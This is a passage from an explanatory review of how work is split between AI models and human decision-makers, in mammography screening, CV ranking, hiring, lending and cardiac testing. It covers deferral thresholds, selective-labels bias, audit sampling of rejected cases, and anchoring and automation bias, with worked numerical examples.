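The model alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either. This is possible because a model that is less accurate overall can be more accurate on the cases where its score is very high or very low. In this configuration, the model correctly set aside 63% of all examinations as normal.

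The comparison favours the design in some ways. Vara, the company that developed the model, funded the study and employed several of its authors. The data contain only cancers that screening had detected, so a cancer that both original readers missed could not lower anyone's score. Leibig and colleagues also assume that radiologists always accept the model's answer on the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring mammograms. In the product they describe, a radiologist would still read the high-scoring mammograms and, after judging one normal, would receive a warning that they could ignore.

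Neural networks are often overconfident, so a score near 0 or 1 does not always mean that a model is reliable. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom therefore used a second output, an estimate of the model's uncertainty about each mammogram. When the estimated uncertainty was low, the model's answer for or against recall stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The team chose the thresholds on half of a set of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half.

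The model settled 38% of examinations. The process recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under ordinary double reading. The model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could check these too, since most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. This would add little work, between four and five extra cases per 1,000 (19% of 23.6). It would also lose some of the benefit, because a radiologist who can cancel the model's recalls will sometimes cancel a correct one.

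The people in such a design receive a harder mix of cases. Verboom said that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the model was unsure about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, 2025). Because of these dependent errors, a radiologist's average accuracy overstates how well they will read the middle group. The Dutch and German tests partly avoid this problem because they used the radiologists' actual decisions on the referred cases. But the radiologists made those decisions while reading ordinary working lists, and they might judge the same images differently in a list without the easy ones.

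### When to defer to a person

Computer scientists study the general problem as "learning to defer." The basic idea is to send a case to a person only if the person's expected errors, plus the cost of their time, are lower than the expected errors of deciding automatically.

Let p be the probability, judged from the model's score, that a case is positive. In an invented example, a false alarm costs 1 unit, a missed cancer costs 50 and a human reading costs 0.05. The reader has the same 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity as in the earlier example. The expected costs of the three options are:

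automatic rejection = 50 × p

automatic recall = 1 × (1 − p)

human reading = 0.05 + 0.15 × 50 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Automatic rejection has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.24%, and automatic recall has the lowest when p is above 10.7%. Between the two, the case should go to the reader. These thresholds follow from the losses and the reader's accuracy, so no one has to decide in advance how much work to automate. The upper threshold is only 10.7% because a reader who dismisses 15% of cancers does a lot of expected harm when one woman in nine has the disease.

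If the reader recognised only 60% of cancers among the referred cases, the two thresholds would move to 0.33% and 4.3%, and fewer cases would be worth referring. Which cases to refer therefore depends on the reader's accuracy on them as well as the model's uncertainty. A reading adds little when a case is equally hard for both, and much more when it is slightly hard for the model but easy for the reader.

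A system can learn this from records that contain the person's decision and the true outcome for each case. It trains one component to classify cases and another to predict whether the classifier or the person is more likely to be right. Training them together lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep. The method needs records of people judging the full range of cases, including the easy ones that the system will later take over. After that, the system gets no new records of people judging those cases, so it can't detect whether they have become better or worse at them.

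The German and Dutch designs are simple versions of this idea. Both used recorded human decisions to choose their thresholds, but they use only the model's output to decide which cases to refer and do not predict which mammograms a particular radiologist would read well.

### Putting a price on the division of work

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of three arrangements in American mammography, where one radiologist normally reads each image. In the first, radiologists read everything. In the second, called delegation, a model classifies the lowest-scoring mammograms as healthy and radiologists read the rest. In the third, the model decides every case. Delegation here has only one threshold, so it is a filter in the terms used above. The study excludes automatic recall on the principle that a follow-up procedure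 should require human expertise.

In the theoretical part of the study, the cheapest arrangement generally shifts from radiologists alone to delegation and then to full automation as the model improves, provided the radiologists are good enough to be worth their cost at the start. If legal liability is stricter for a machine's mistakes than for a doctor's, the choice shifts back towards people.

Ahsen and colleagues tested delegation on 25,657 mammograms, using the scores of 18 algorithms from an international competition. With low estimates of algorithm and litigation costs, delegation to the best algorithm cost $343.69 per mammogram, compared with $497.92 for radiologists alone. With high estimates, the figures were $456.53 and $553.10. They report savings of 17.5% to 30.1%, although their dollar amounts give 31.0% for the upper end. Under the high estimates, delegation was worthwhile only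 for the four best algorithms.

These savings depend on several assumptions about costs:

- A human reading costs $167 and follow-up tests cost between about $1,220 and $2,610, both from American reimbursement and use data.
- The price of the model comes from the competition's prize money divided by the number of mammograms, which gives about $6 or $43 each.
- A missed cancer costs the organisation $756,156 or $1,157,866, based on compensation paid in malpractice claims.
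- The prevalence of cancer is 0.127%, the incidence in the broader population.

For the third assumption, the study defines the litigation cost as an expected value that allows for the chance that a patient never sues, but the amounts it uses are average payments on claims, as if every missed cancer led to a claim. At the lower amount, a radiologist who misses 14.4% of cancers creates about $138 in expected litigation costs per mammogram, almost as much as the reading costs. A smaller litigation cost would lower the estimated cost of rejection and raise the best threshold. The study counts harm to the patient only through what she might win in court.

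The fourth assumption, a prevalence of 0.127%, has the opposite effect. That is about a sixth of the rate in the San Francisco data. The competition's own sample had a prevalence of 1.10%, which the team lowered by leaving out cancers. If more of the women screened had cancer, each automatic rejection would be riskier. The team also searched for the cheapest threshold on the same samples it used to calculate the costs, which tends to overstate savings. So the percentages are better evidence that delegation can save money than of how much a particular clinic would save.

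*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares screening scenarios on both health and cost. The scenario with the largest saving in screening costs, €29,376, let the model alone handle the low-risk examinations and gave the others a single human reading. It gained 5.2 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), compared with 10.8 in the main scenario, which kept two readers for the riskier examinations. An organisation that looked only at its screening budget would therefore have chosen the option with less than half the health gain.

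### Ranking without rejection

A model that ranks cases also goes first but needs no threshold. If people go through the whole list, ranking doesn't reduce how much they read, but they reach the promising cases earlier, when they are less tired and have more time to act.

In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a CV-ranking tool they had built for AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic jobs. A hiring committee uploads applicants' CVs, and the tool orders them by similarity to the job advertisement. As members mark CVs as relevant or irrelevant, a small statistical model learns their preferences and reorders the rest. The tool discards this model at the end of the session, so it never learns from past hiring decisions.

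Real applications with known correct answers are private, so the team had a language model write 300 CVs for a real vacancy in computer science. The CVs fell into four equal tiers of quality, with the top two counting as relevant. The main measure was reading depth, the share of the pile that a committee must read to see 95% of the relevant CVs. This was 49% in the tool's order and 95% in an arbitrary order. Because half the CVs were relevant, the committee would have had to read 47.5% of the pile even in a perfect order.

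The audit then found that the test was flawed because the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top tier (5,263 characters) was longer than the longest in any other tier (5,243), so sorting by length alone put all 75 top candidates first. Measures of quality at the top of the list therefore could not distinguish a useful tool from one that only counted characters. Reading depth was less affected, since a reader using the length-sorted list had to go through 64% of the pile to reach the last relevant CVs.

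To fix this, Mohammadi and colleagues generated a new set in which every CV was meant to have 700 to 800 words. The correlation between length and quality fell from 0.86 to 0.40. After a committee had labelled 24 CVs, the reading depth was 48%, so the main result held. But the new set also allowed a shortcut, because counting mentions of the publication venues named in the advertisement gave the same reading depth without any labels. The new test shows that the tool doesn't depend on length, but not how it would perform on real applicants, whose merits are harder to count. The evaluation also used no human judgements.

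The figure of half the pile also doesn't carry over to other vacancies. When the team reduced the share of relevant CVs to 10%, the committee needed only 16% of the pile. The ranking was further from perfect, though, because the committee needed 1.63 times as many CVs as it would with a perfect ranking, compared with 1.06 times in the original set. If a committee kept the 16% cutoff for a pile in which half the applicants were suitable, it would see at most a third of the suitable ones.

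The first version of the tool had a button that suggested labelling the CV the model was least sure about. This is a standard way to train a model with few labels, but here the person giving the labels also has to do the reading. After 120 labels, the committee had seen only 22 relevant CVs and needed to find 121 more to reach 95% of them, so it would have to read at least 241 of the 300 CVs. The measured reading depth was 82%, worse than the 65% needed with no labels at all. The button now suggests CVs from across the range of scores.

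The tool also sorts the CVs into four priority levels by applying fixed cut-offs to its scores. It placed 96% of the CVs in the two middle levels after 24 labels and only 41% after 120. The order of the CVs had hardly changed, but the model had become more confident. A committee that read only certain levels would therefore get a very different shortlist depending on how many labels it had given.

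### How a ranking becomes a filter

Ranking CVs saves reading only if people stop before the end of the list, and real committees cannot tell when they have reached 95% of the relevant CVs. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) examines this with the human resources department of a large European company. Its recruiters chose the order in which the hiring software listed applicants, for instance by surname, and aimed to spend about a minute on each. Some read the whole list, while others stopped once they had found enough applicants who met the minimum requirements.

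The paper calls the two habits best-k and good-k, where k is the number of people to select. A best-k recruiter scores everyone and takes the top k, so the order makes no difference as long as the scoring is consistent. A good-k recruiter takes the first k who are good enough, so the order partly decides who gets selected.

Suppose that 120 people apply, 30 of them meet the requirements, and a recruiter needs six to interview. If the order of the applications is unrelated to their quality, the recruiter will on average find the sixth suitable applicant after reading about 23. The other 97 applications, including 24 from suitable people, remain unopened, which has the same result for those applicants as rejection. The best applicant has only a one in five chance of being among the six.

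A model's ranking makes stopping early less harmful on average. Alvarez and colleagues simulated selecting six from 120 applicants and varied how closely the applicants' order matched their true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, a recruiter who stopped early chose people nearly as good as a full search would have found, and with a perfect ranking the choices were identical. The remaining harm falls on suitable applicants whom the model ranks too low. An applicant near the bottom of one employer's random order may be higher in the next employer's, but if several employers use the same model, the same people may be near the bottom each time.

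Reading every application can lead to worse choices if the recruiter tires. The simulations include a recruiter whose judgements become less consistent with each application, so identical applicants can receive different scores depending on their places in the list. When outstanding applicants were rare, this recruiter sometimes chose better people by stopping early than by reading to the end. This result depends on severe fatigue. By the last of the 120 applications, the typical error is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the late scores are mostly noise. The study did not measure fatigue in real recruiters, and one who took breaks might do much better.

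An employer can find out whether its ranker has become a filter by recording how far down each list its recruiters read. The score of the last application they open is the effective threshold. It varies between vacancies with the number of suitable applicants and the time available, even if the model stays the same. If someone reads a random sample of the applications below that point, the employer can estimate the false omission rate just as it would for a deliberate rejection rule.

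## Finding errors among cases that no one reviews

In the running example, the model filter passes 2,070 mammograms to readers, 90 of them from women with cancer, and rejects 7,930, 10 of them from women with cancer. Suppose the service establishes the true outcome for every woman whose mammogram reached a reader, and calculates the filter's sensitivity from those records. It knows of 90 cancers, all of which the filter flagged, so it measures a sensitivity of 100%. It would still measure 100% if the filter had passed on only 50 of the 100 cancers, because it doesn't record outcomes for the mammograms the filter rejects.

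Measured specificity, by contrast, is too low. The filter flagged all 1,980 women whom the service has confirmed as healthy, so its specificity appears to be zero.

The same thing happens wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues that named the problem, uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they would return for trial. Medical statisticians had long called the problem verification bias, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published what became the standard correction for it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

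### The standard correction and its limits

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) apply the correction to an invented study in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy after an abnormal scan, but a few patients with normal scans also have a biopsy.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
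| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal in 35 of 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%. The correction fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that cancer is equally common in patients with the same scan result, whether or not they had a biopsy. Two thirds of biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which gives an estimated 50 among all 400 patients with normal scans. The correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% (67 of 117 cancers) and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

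The assumption would fail if doctors had chosen the 40 patients with normal scans because they could feel a lump. If only 2% of the other 360 had cancer, the scan would have missed about 12 cancers instead of 50, and its true sensitivity would be about 85%.

The result also depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

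They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, measuring accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it (0.5 is chance). The true AUC was 0.75. When 10% of people had their outcomes verified, mostly those with high scores, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people with complete outcomes would have been about as precise. Verifying 60% of people hardly helped if almost none of them came from the lowest-scoring 40%, where the missed cases were.

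Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, propose two new versions of these methods. Both versions also assume that nothing outside the recorded data influences which cases get verified. None of these methods works if nobody checks any of a filter's rejections, because the correction needs the share of positive cases among verified rejections, which is undefined when there are none.

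*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under two conditions. Unrecorded information must not affect both the selection and the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection (overlap). Filters and human screeners tend to break different conditions. A filter meets the first because it uses only recorded data, but it breaks the second because a case below its threshold has no chance of getting through. A human screener lets through some cases of most kinds, but may act on unrecorded information such as a tone of voice or a worried look. People can also break the overlap condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) mentions New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

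### Retraining on the cases that got through

Missing outcomes also affect the next version of a model if the organisation retrains it on its own records. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can leave a model as far from the right one as its design allows.

Their example can be retold in terms of loans. A tenth of applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number. At zero it accepts everyone, and above zero it favours A. If the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only group A, and retraining on those loans pushes the number to its maximum. Retraining on outcomes for all applicants would have set it to zero. The lender rejects nine in ten applicants who would have repaid, but its records don't reveal the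 error because every loan it makes is repaid.

Some developers instead count every unchecked case as negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes this practice in medicine, where training data often label untested patients as healthy. Suppose two groups are equally likely to be ill, but doctors test 80% of the ill patients in one group and 50% in the other. The less-tested group will look healthier in the records, and a model trained on them may recommend even fewer tests for that group. Chang and Wiens give the example of women, whom doctors under-test for heart disease. In the screening example, this practice would label the 10 rejected cancers as healthy and train the next model to reject similar images.

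De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a more selective way to fill in missing outcomes, which is to use experts' rejections as the outcome only for the kinds of cases they almost always reject. They tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. It made almost no difference to measured accuracy on the real data, because staff had rejected few calls that consistently. It helped in a partly simulated version, but that version was designed so that the consistent rejections were correct. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may instead share a misconception. The method doesn't help with a model's own rejections, because a model with a fixed threshold always gives the same decision on the same case, whether or not that decision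 is correct.

Lenders have a similar practice called reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, for example by extrapolating from accepted ones (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). Valdrighi and colleagues more cautiously train the model against the worst outcomes that rejected applicants could plausibly have had. This limits how far retraining can go wrong, but the less the lender knows about those applicants, the looser the limit. If a lender knows nothing about a group, the group's repayment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

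### Sampling the rejected cases

Sending a random sample of rejected cases for full review supplies the missing outcomes directly. Every rejected case has the same known chance of selection, so the sample meets both conditions for an exact answer. However, the sample has to be large when missed cases are rare.

Suppose the screening service draws 1,000 of its 7,930 rejected mammograms at random, examines the women thoroughly and finds no cancer. If 0.3% of the rejected women had cancer, the sample would still contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the service can therefore rule out only rates above 0.3%. (A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit after n clean cases at about 3 ÷ n.) A rate of 0.3% would mean about 24 missed cancers among the 7,930 rejections. Since the filter passed on 90 cancers, its sensitivity could be as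 low as 90 out of 114, or 79%.

The next table extends the calculation to samples that contain cancers. Its upper limits are slightly high because they don't account for the sample covering an eighth of all rejections. Accounting for this would lower the limit of 24 to about 22.

| Cancers found in a sample of 1,000 | Best estimate of cancers missed | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Filter's sensitivity: best estimate | Filter's sensitivity: lower limit |
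|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 100% | 79% |
| 1 | 8 | 38 | 92% | 71% |
| 2 | 16 | 50 | 85% | 64% |
| 3 | 24 | 61 | 79% | 59% |

The filter in the example missed 10 cancers, and the sample has about a one in four chance of containing none of them. An audit that finds no cancers is therefore weak evidence that the filter is good. Doubling the sample to 2,000 would raise the lower limit after such an audit to 88%.

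These limits also assume that the review finds every cancer in the sample. If the service only asks a reader with a sensitivity of 85% to look at the 1,000 images again, the filter could have missed 28 cancers even if the reader finds none, and the lower limit on the filter's sensitivity falls to 76%. The cancers that a filter rejects are likely to be subtle. If the reader recognises 35% of those, as in the earlier example, the filter could have missed 68 cancers even if the reader finds none, which would make its sensitivity 57%.

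Audits are much more informative when positive cases are common. In the earlier example with 30% prevalence, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity rejected 6,600 of 10,000 cases, 300 of them positive. A random sample of 1,000 rejected cases would contain about 45 positives, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity as between roughly 87% and 93%. An employer with many suitable applicants can therefore learn more from an audit than a screening service can from one of the same size.

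Lawyers use this kind of audit when a lawsuit requires a company to hand over relevant documents. Software ranks the company's files by likely relevance, and the lawyers read the high-ranked files and then a random sample of the discarded ones. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the false omission rate. A low rate can be misleading if the discarded pile is large. Suppose a review finds 7,000 relevant documents and discards a million files with an elusion rate of 0.3%. The discarded files then contain 3,000 relevant documents, so the review has found only 70% of them. Reading a document is usually enough to establish whether it is relevant, which makes legal audits easier than medical ones, where a rejected patient needs another test.

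### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed cases are probably more common just below the threshold than far below it, so an auditor may want to review a larger share of the cases near it. Suppose 1,930 of the rejected mammograms scored just below the threshold and 6,000 scored far below it. The service reviews 750 of the near-threshold mammograms and 250 of the low-scoring ones. Each cancer it finds near the threshold then stands for 2.6 cancers (1,930 ÷ 750), and each one it finds among the low scores stands for 24. Without these weights, the filter would look worse than it is, because the sample overrepresents the riskier cases. If 8 of the 10 missed cancers were near the threshold, the unweighted estimate would average 25.

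If all 10 missed cancers have scores near the threshold, this design roughly halves the typical error of the estimate, from about 8 cancers to about 4. But if two of them have low scores, the typical error is almost 8 again, because each cancer found among the low scores adds 24 to the estimate. Finding no cancers also guarantees less than it would in a plain random sample, because with only 250 low-scoring mammograms sampled, about 70 cancers could remain among the other low scores. Heavy sampling near the threshold therefore works well if the model's scores are reliable, but poorly if the model makes confident mistakes, which an audit most needs to find.

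### Waiting for missed cases to surface

Follow-up can reveal missed cases without extra tests, as when interval cancers appear in a registry. This method assumes that a missed case is diagnosed within the follow-up period and appears in records the service can access. A slow-growing cancer may be diagnosed too late to count, and one that appears after two years may not have been visible on the original image.

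Checking some cases with a definitive test and others only by follow-up can itself bias the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. If the reference test for positive results is better than the one for negative results, the scan's sensitivity and specificity will both look too high.

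### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people screen similar cases, one may accept cases that another would reject, which can reveal how those cases turn out. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two recruiters. The strict recruiter interviews 100 and finds 40 suitable, while the lenient one interviews 200 and finds 50 suitable. Random assignment should make the two groups alike, so the lenient recruiter's 100 extra interviews produced 10 extra suitable applicants. If the lenient recruiter would interview everyone the strict one would, about 10% of the applicants only the lenient one would interview are suitable.

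Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what such comparisons can establish about all applicants, including the 800 whom even the lenient recruiter rejected. Without further assumptions, the example shows only that between 50 and 850 of every 1,000 applicants are suitable. An exact answer requires assuming that the difference in how the recruiters treat an applicant is unrelated to any hidden signs that the applicant is suitable. The 10% would then apply to all 1,000 applicants, so 100 would be suitable and the lenient recruiter would have missed half of them. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, so they also derive the tightest possible ranges without it.

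Decision-makers can also differ in skill. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, one judge finds 59% of defendants liable for negligence and another finds 51% liable. The first judge is more accurate, holding 95% of negligent people and only 5% of careful people liable, while the second holds 55% of negligent people and 45% of careful people liable. A researcher who assumed from the overall rates that the first judge was harsher towards everyone would be wrong, because that judge is far more lenient towards careful people.

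A single filter with a fixed threshold offers no such comparison. An organisation could create one by lowering the threshold on randomly chosen days and checking the extra cases that get through. This would measure the misses just below the usual threshold but not those further down.

### Passing uncertain cases on purpose

An organisation can also use the model to search for errors by having it select some cases because their outcomes would be informative. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and only about a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

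The team built two models from the outcomes of 2,617 applicants whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected applicants from the 39,947 who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The conventional model selected those with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploratory model added a bonus for uncertainty to that chance, with larger bonuses for applicants whose backgrounds were rare in the data. For example, an applicant with a 10% chance and a 15-point bonus would score 25 and rank above one with a 20% chance and a 2-point bonus, who would score 22. After every 100 applications, the team updated both models with the new outcomes.

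| | Company's recruiters | Conventional model | Exploratory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants whom the company hired or would have hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

The percentages hired under the two models are estimates, because the models selected many applicants whom the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred whether those applicants would have been hired from the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the recorded data, which is plausible because they saw only what applicants had submitted online.

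The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the team also checked the assumption by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. If recruiters could spot hidden merit, the strict ones should have chosen better applicants, but the people they chose were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient recruiters. Among borderline applicants, who would get an interview only from a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

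The study is good evidence that exploration need not greatly lower the share of selected applicants whom the company hires. Performance ratings existed for too few people to show whether the models chose better workers. The evidence that exploration helps a model learn is weaker. Neither model clearly improved during the 16 months, but the test probably understated how much they could have learned, because it used past data. If the exploratory model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the company had interviewed only five, the model could learn from only those five.

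Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which one group's applicants gradually improved until the company would have hired all of them. When this group was Black applicants, the exploratory model adjusted to the change much sooner, because the conventional model rarely selected any of them. But exploration can't replace a random audit, because applicants with common backgrounds and low scores get only a small bonus. The model may never select them, so its confident mistakes about them may go undetected.

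### When only new outcomes will do

Selective labels can hide a model's errors, and training on them can sometimes make the model rank patients the wrong way round. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome. This is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries (catheterisation), but only for selected patients.

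In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 50 of them have disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors notice other warning signs in most of these 50, so they test 45 of them and only 38 of the 950 healthy patients. Of those tested, 54% have the disease. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them have the disease. Doctors test 90% of this group regardless of other signs, so 30% of those tested have the disease. A model trained on the tested patients will predict a higher risk for normal ECGs than for abnormal ones. But among untested patients, the true rates are 0.5% for normal ECGs and 30% for abnormal ones.

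Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in data from an American emergency department. They trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery, and the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. They then tested the models on 65,854 visits in which patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, using major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute for the missing diagnosis. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance. An emergency department that used such a model to decide whom to test would tend to pick the wrong patients, even though the model had done well among patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

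The change of outcome could explain part of the fall, because these events can have other causes and many missed cases never lead to one. But models trained on types of heart attack did much better on the same patients and events. Their AUCs ranged from 0.680 to 0.709, even though their training data also came only from patients whom doctors had selected for testing, in this case at a Chinese hospital. A model trained on unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Among patients in the lowest tenth of its scores, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the highest tenth.

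Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones, a common correction, may not help. In a simulation, a model trained without weights had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients. Weights calculated from the ECG alone left it at 0.378. Weights that also used the other clinical signs doctors used to decide whom to test raised it to 0.638, but a hospital can calculate these weights only if it has recorded those signs. Training only on disease that the ECG can show also raised the AUC to 0.638, but such a model can't find patients whose disease is invisible on an ECG.

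A hospital that hasn't recorded why its doctors tested some patients can't recover those reasons from its existing data, however large the data set. Nor can an organisation use existing data to estimate errors on a kind of case its filter has never let through, or, in practice, to get a stable estimate when it has verified too few misses. In all three situations, the organisation needs to collect new outcomes. Randomly catheterising people with normal ECGs would be hard to justify because the procedure is invasive, so a hospital would have to rely mainly on following untested patients for longer and recording why doctors test the others.

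In some settings, even follow-up can't supply the missing outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover, and nobody can then observe whether that patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened had life support continued. A model can learn from these judgements, but if the experts are too pessimistic in the same way as the treating doctors, the model will be too.

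## Showing the model's advice before or after the human judgement

A model used as an adviser cannot reject a case by itself. Its answers, right or wrong, affect the decision only when a person accepts them. Much of the research on advisers therefore compares showing people the model's answer first (AI-first) with having them record their own answer before they see the model's (human-first).

### Anchoring, automation bias and neglect

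Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring, the pull of a first judgement or suggestion on the next one, among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked unaided at first and repeated the task two weeks later with a model's estimates. A common measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

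weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the model estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the model's estimate is 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so this influence isn't necessarily a mistake, but anchoring does harm when bad suggestions influence the expert as much as good ones.

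Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without looking for evidence against it. A person may overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation, as when a recruiter adopts a model's biased ranking. Rosbach and colleagues measured how often an expert's correct estimate became wrong after incorrect advice and found a rate of about 7%. The experts never repeated the task without the model, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

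People also neglect good advice, as when hospital staff dismiss correct alerts. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that giving physicians access to a large language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic scores, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave a model's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. A radiologist who assumes this independence will be too confident when the model agrees with them, because the radiologist and the model often err on the same cases.

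### What reliance does to sensitivity

The running example shows what these habits do to the error rates. The reader has a sensitivity of 85% and the model 90%. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 cancers the model alone is right about 13.5 and the reader alone is right about 8.5. They agree on the other 78, so advice can't change the reader's answer there unless it makes the reader doubt a shared view. The sensitivity after advice is:

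final sensitivity = reader's sensitivity + a × (share only the model gets right) − b × (share only the reader gets right)

Here a is how often the reader switches to the model's answer when the model is right, and b is how often the reader switches when it is wrong. Suppose the reader can't tell good advice from bad and switches in half of all disagreements. The reader then catches 6.75 cancers they would have missed alone and misses 4.25 they would have caught, which gives 87.5%, halfway between 85% and 90%.

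This happens at any rate of switching. The difference between the two shares in the formula always equals the difference between the two sensitivities, because the cases that both get right cancel out. When a and b are equal, the formula therefore reduces to a weighted average:

final sensitivity = (1 − a) × reader's sensitivity + a × model's sensitivity

An average can't be higher than the better of its two parts, even if the errors are dependent. To beat the model, the reader has to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. A reader who switches in 60% of disagreements when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong detects 8.1 cancers they would have missed and misses 1.7 they would have detected, which gives a detection rate of about 91%.

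The benefit shrinks when the reader's and the model's errors overlap. Under the moderate dependence used earlier, the model catches only 9.3 of the cancers that the reader misses, and the same rates of 60% and 20% give 89.7%, slightly less than the model achieves alone.

Sensitivity can also make a reader look better at judging the model's advice than they are, because it counts only women with cancer. Among these women, the model is right whenever it flags a mammogram and wrong whenever it doesn't. A reader who accepts 60% of the flags they disagree with, and 20% of the model's "normal" results, will reach 91% sensitivity even if they cannot tell good advice from bad. The false alarms among the 9,900 healthy women show whether the reader can.

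| How the reader handles disagreements | Cancers found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 85 | 495 |
| Switches in half of them | 87.5 | 1,238 |
| Switches in 60% when the model is right, 20% when it is wrong | 91.4 | 634 |
| Accepts 60% of flags and 20% of "normal" results, right or wrong | 91.4 | 1,544 |
| Always follows the model | 90 | 1,980 |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two switching rates under other names. Its relative AI reliance is a, and its relative self-reliance is 1 minus b. Ideally, both are 100%. Calculating them requires the person's answer before the advice. Cases where the person already agreed with the model don't count, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

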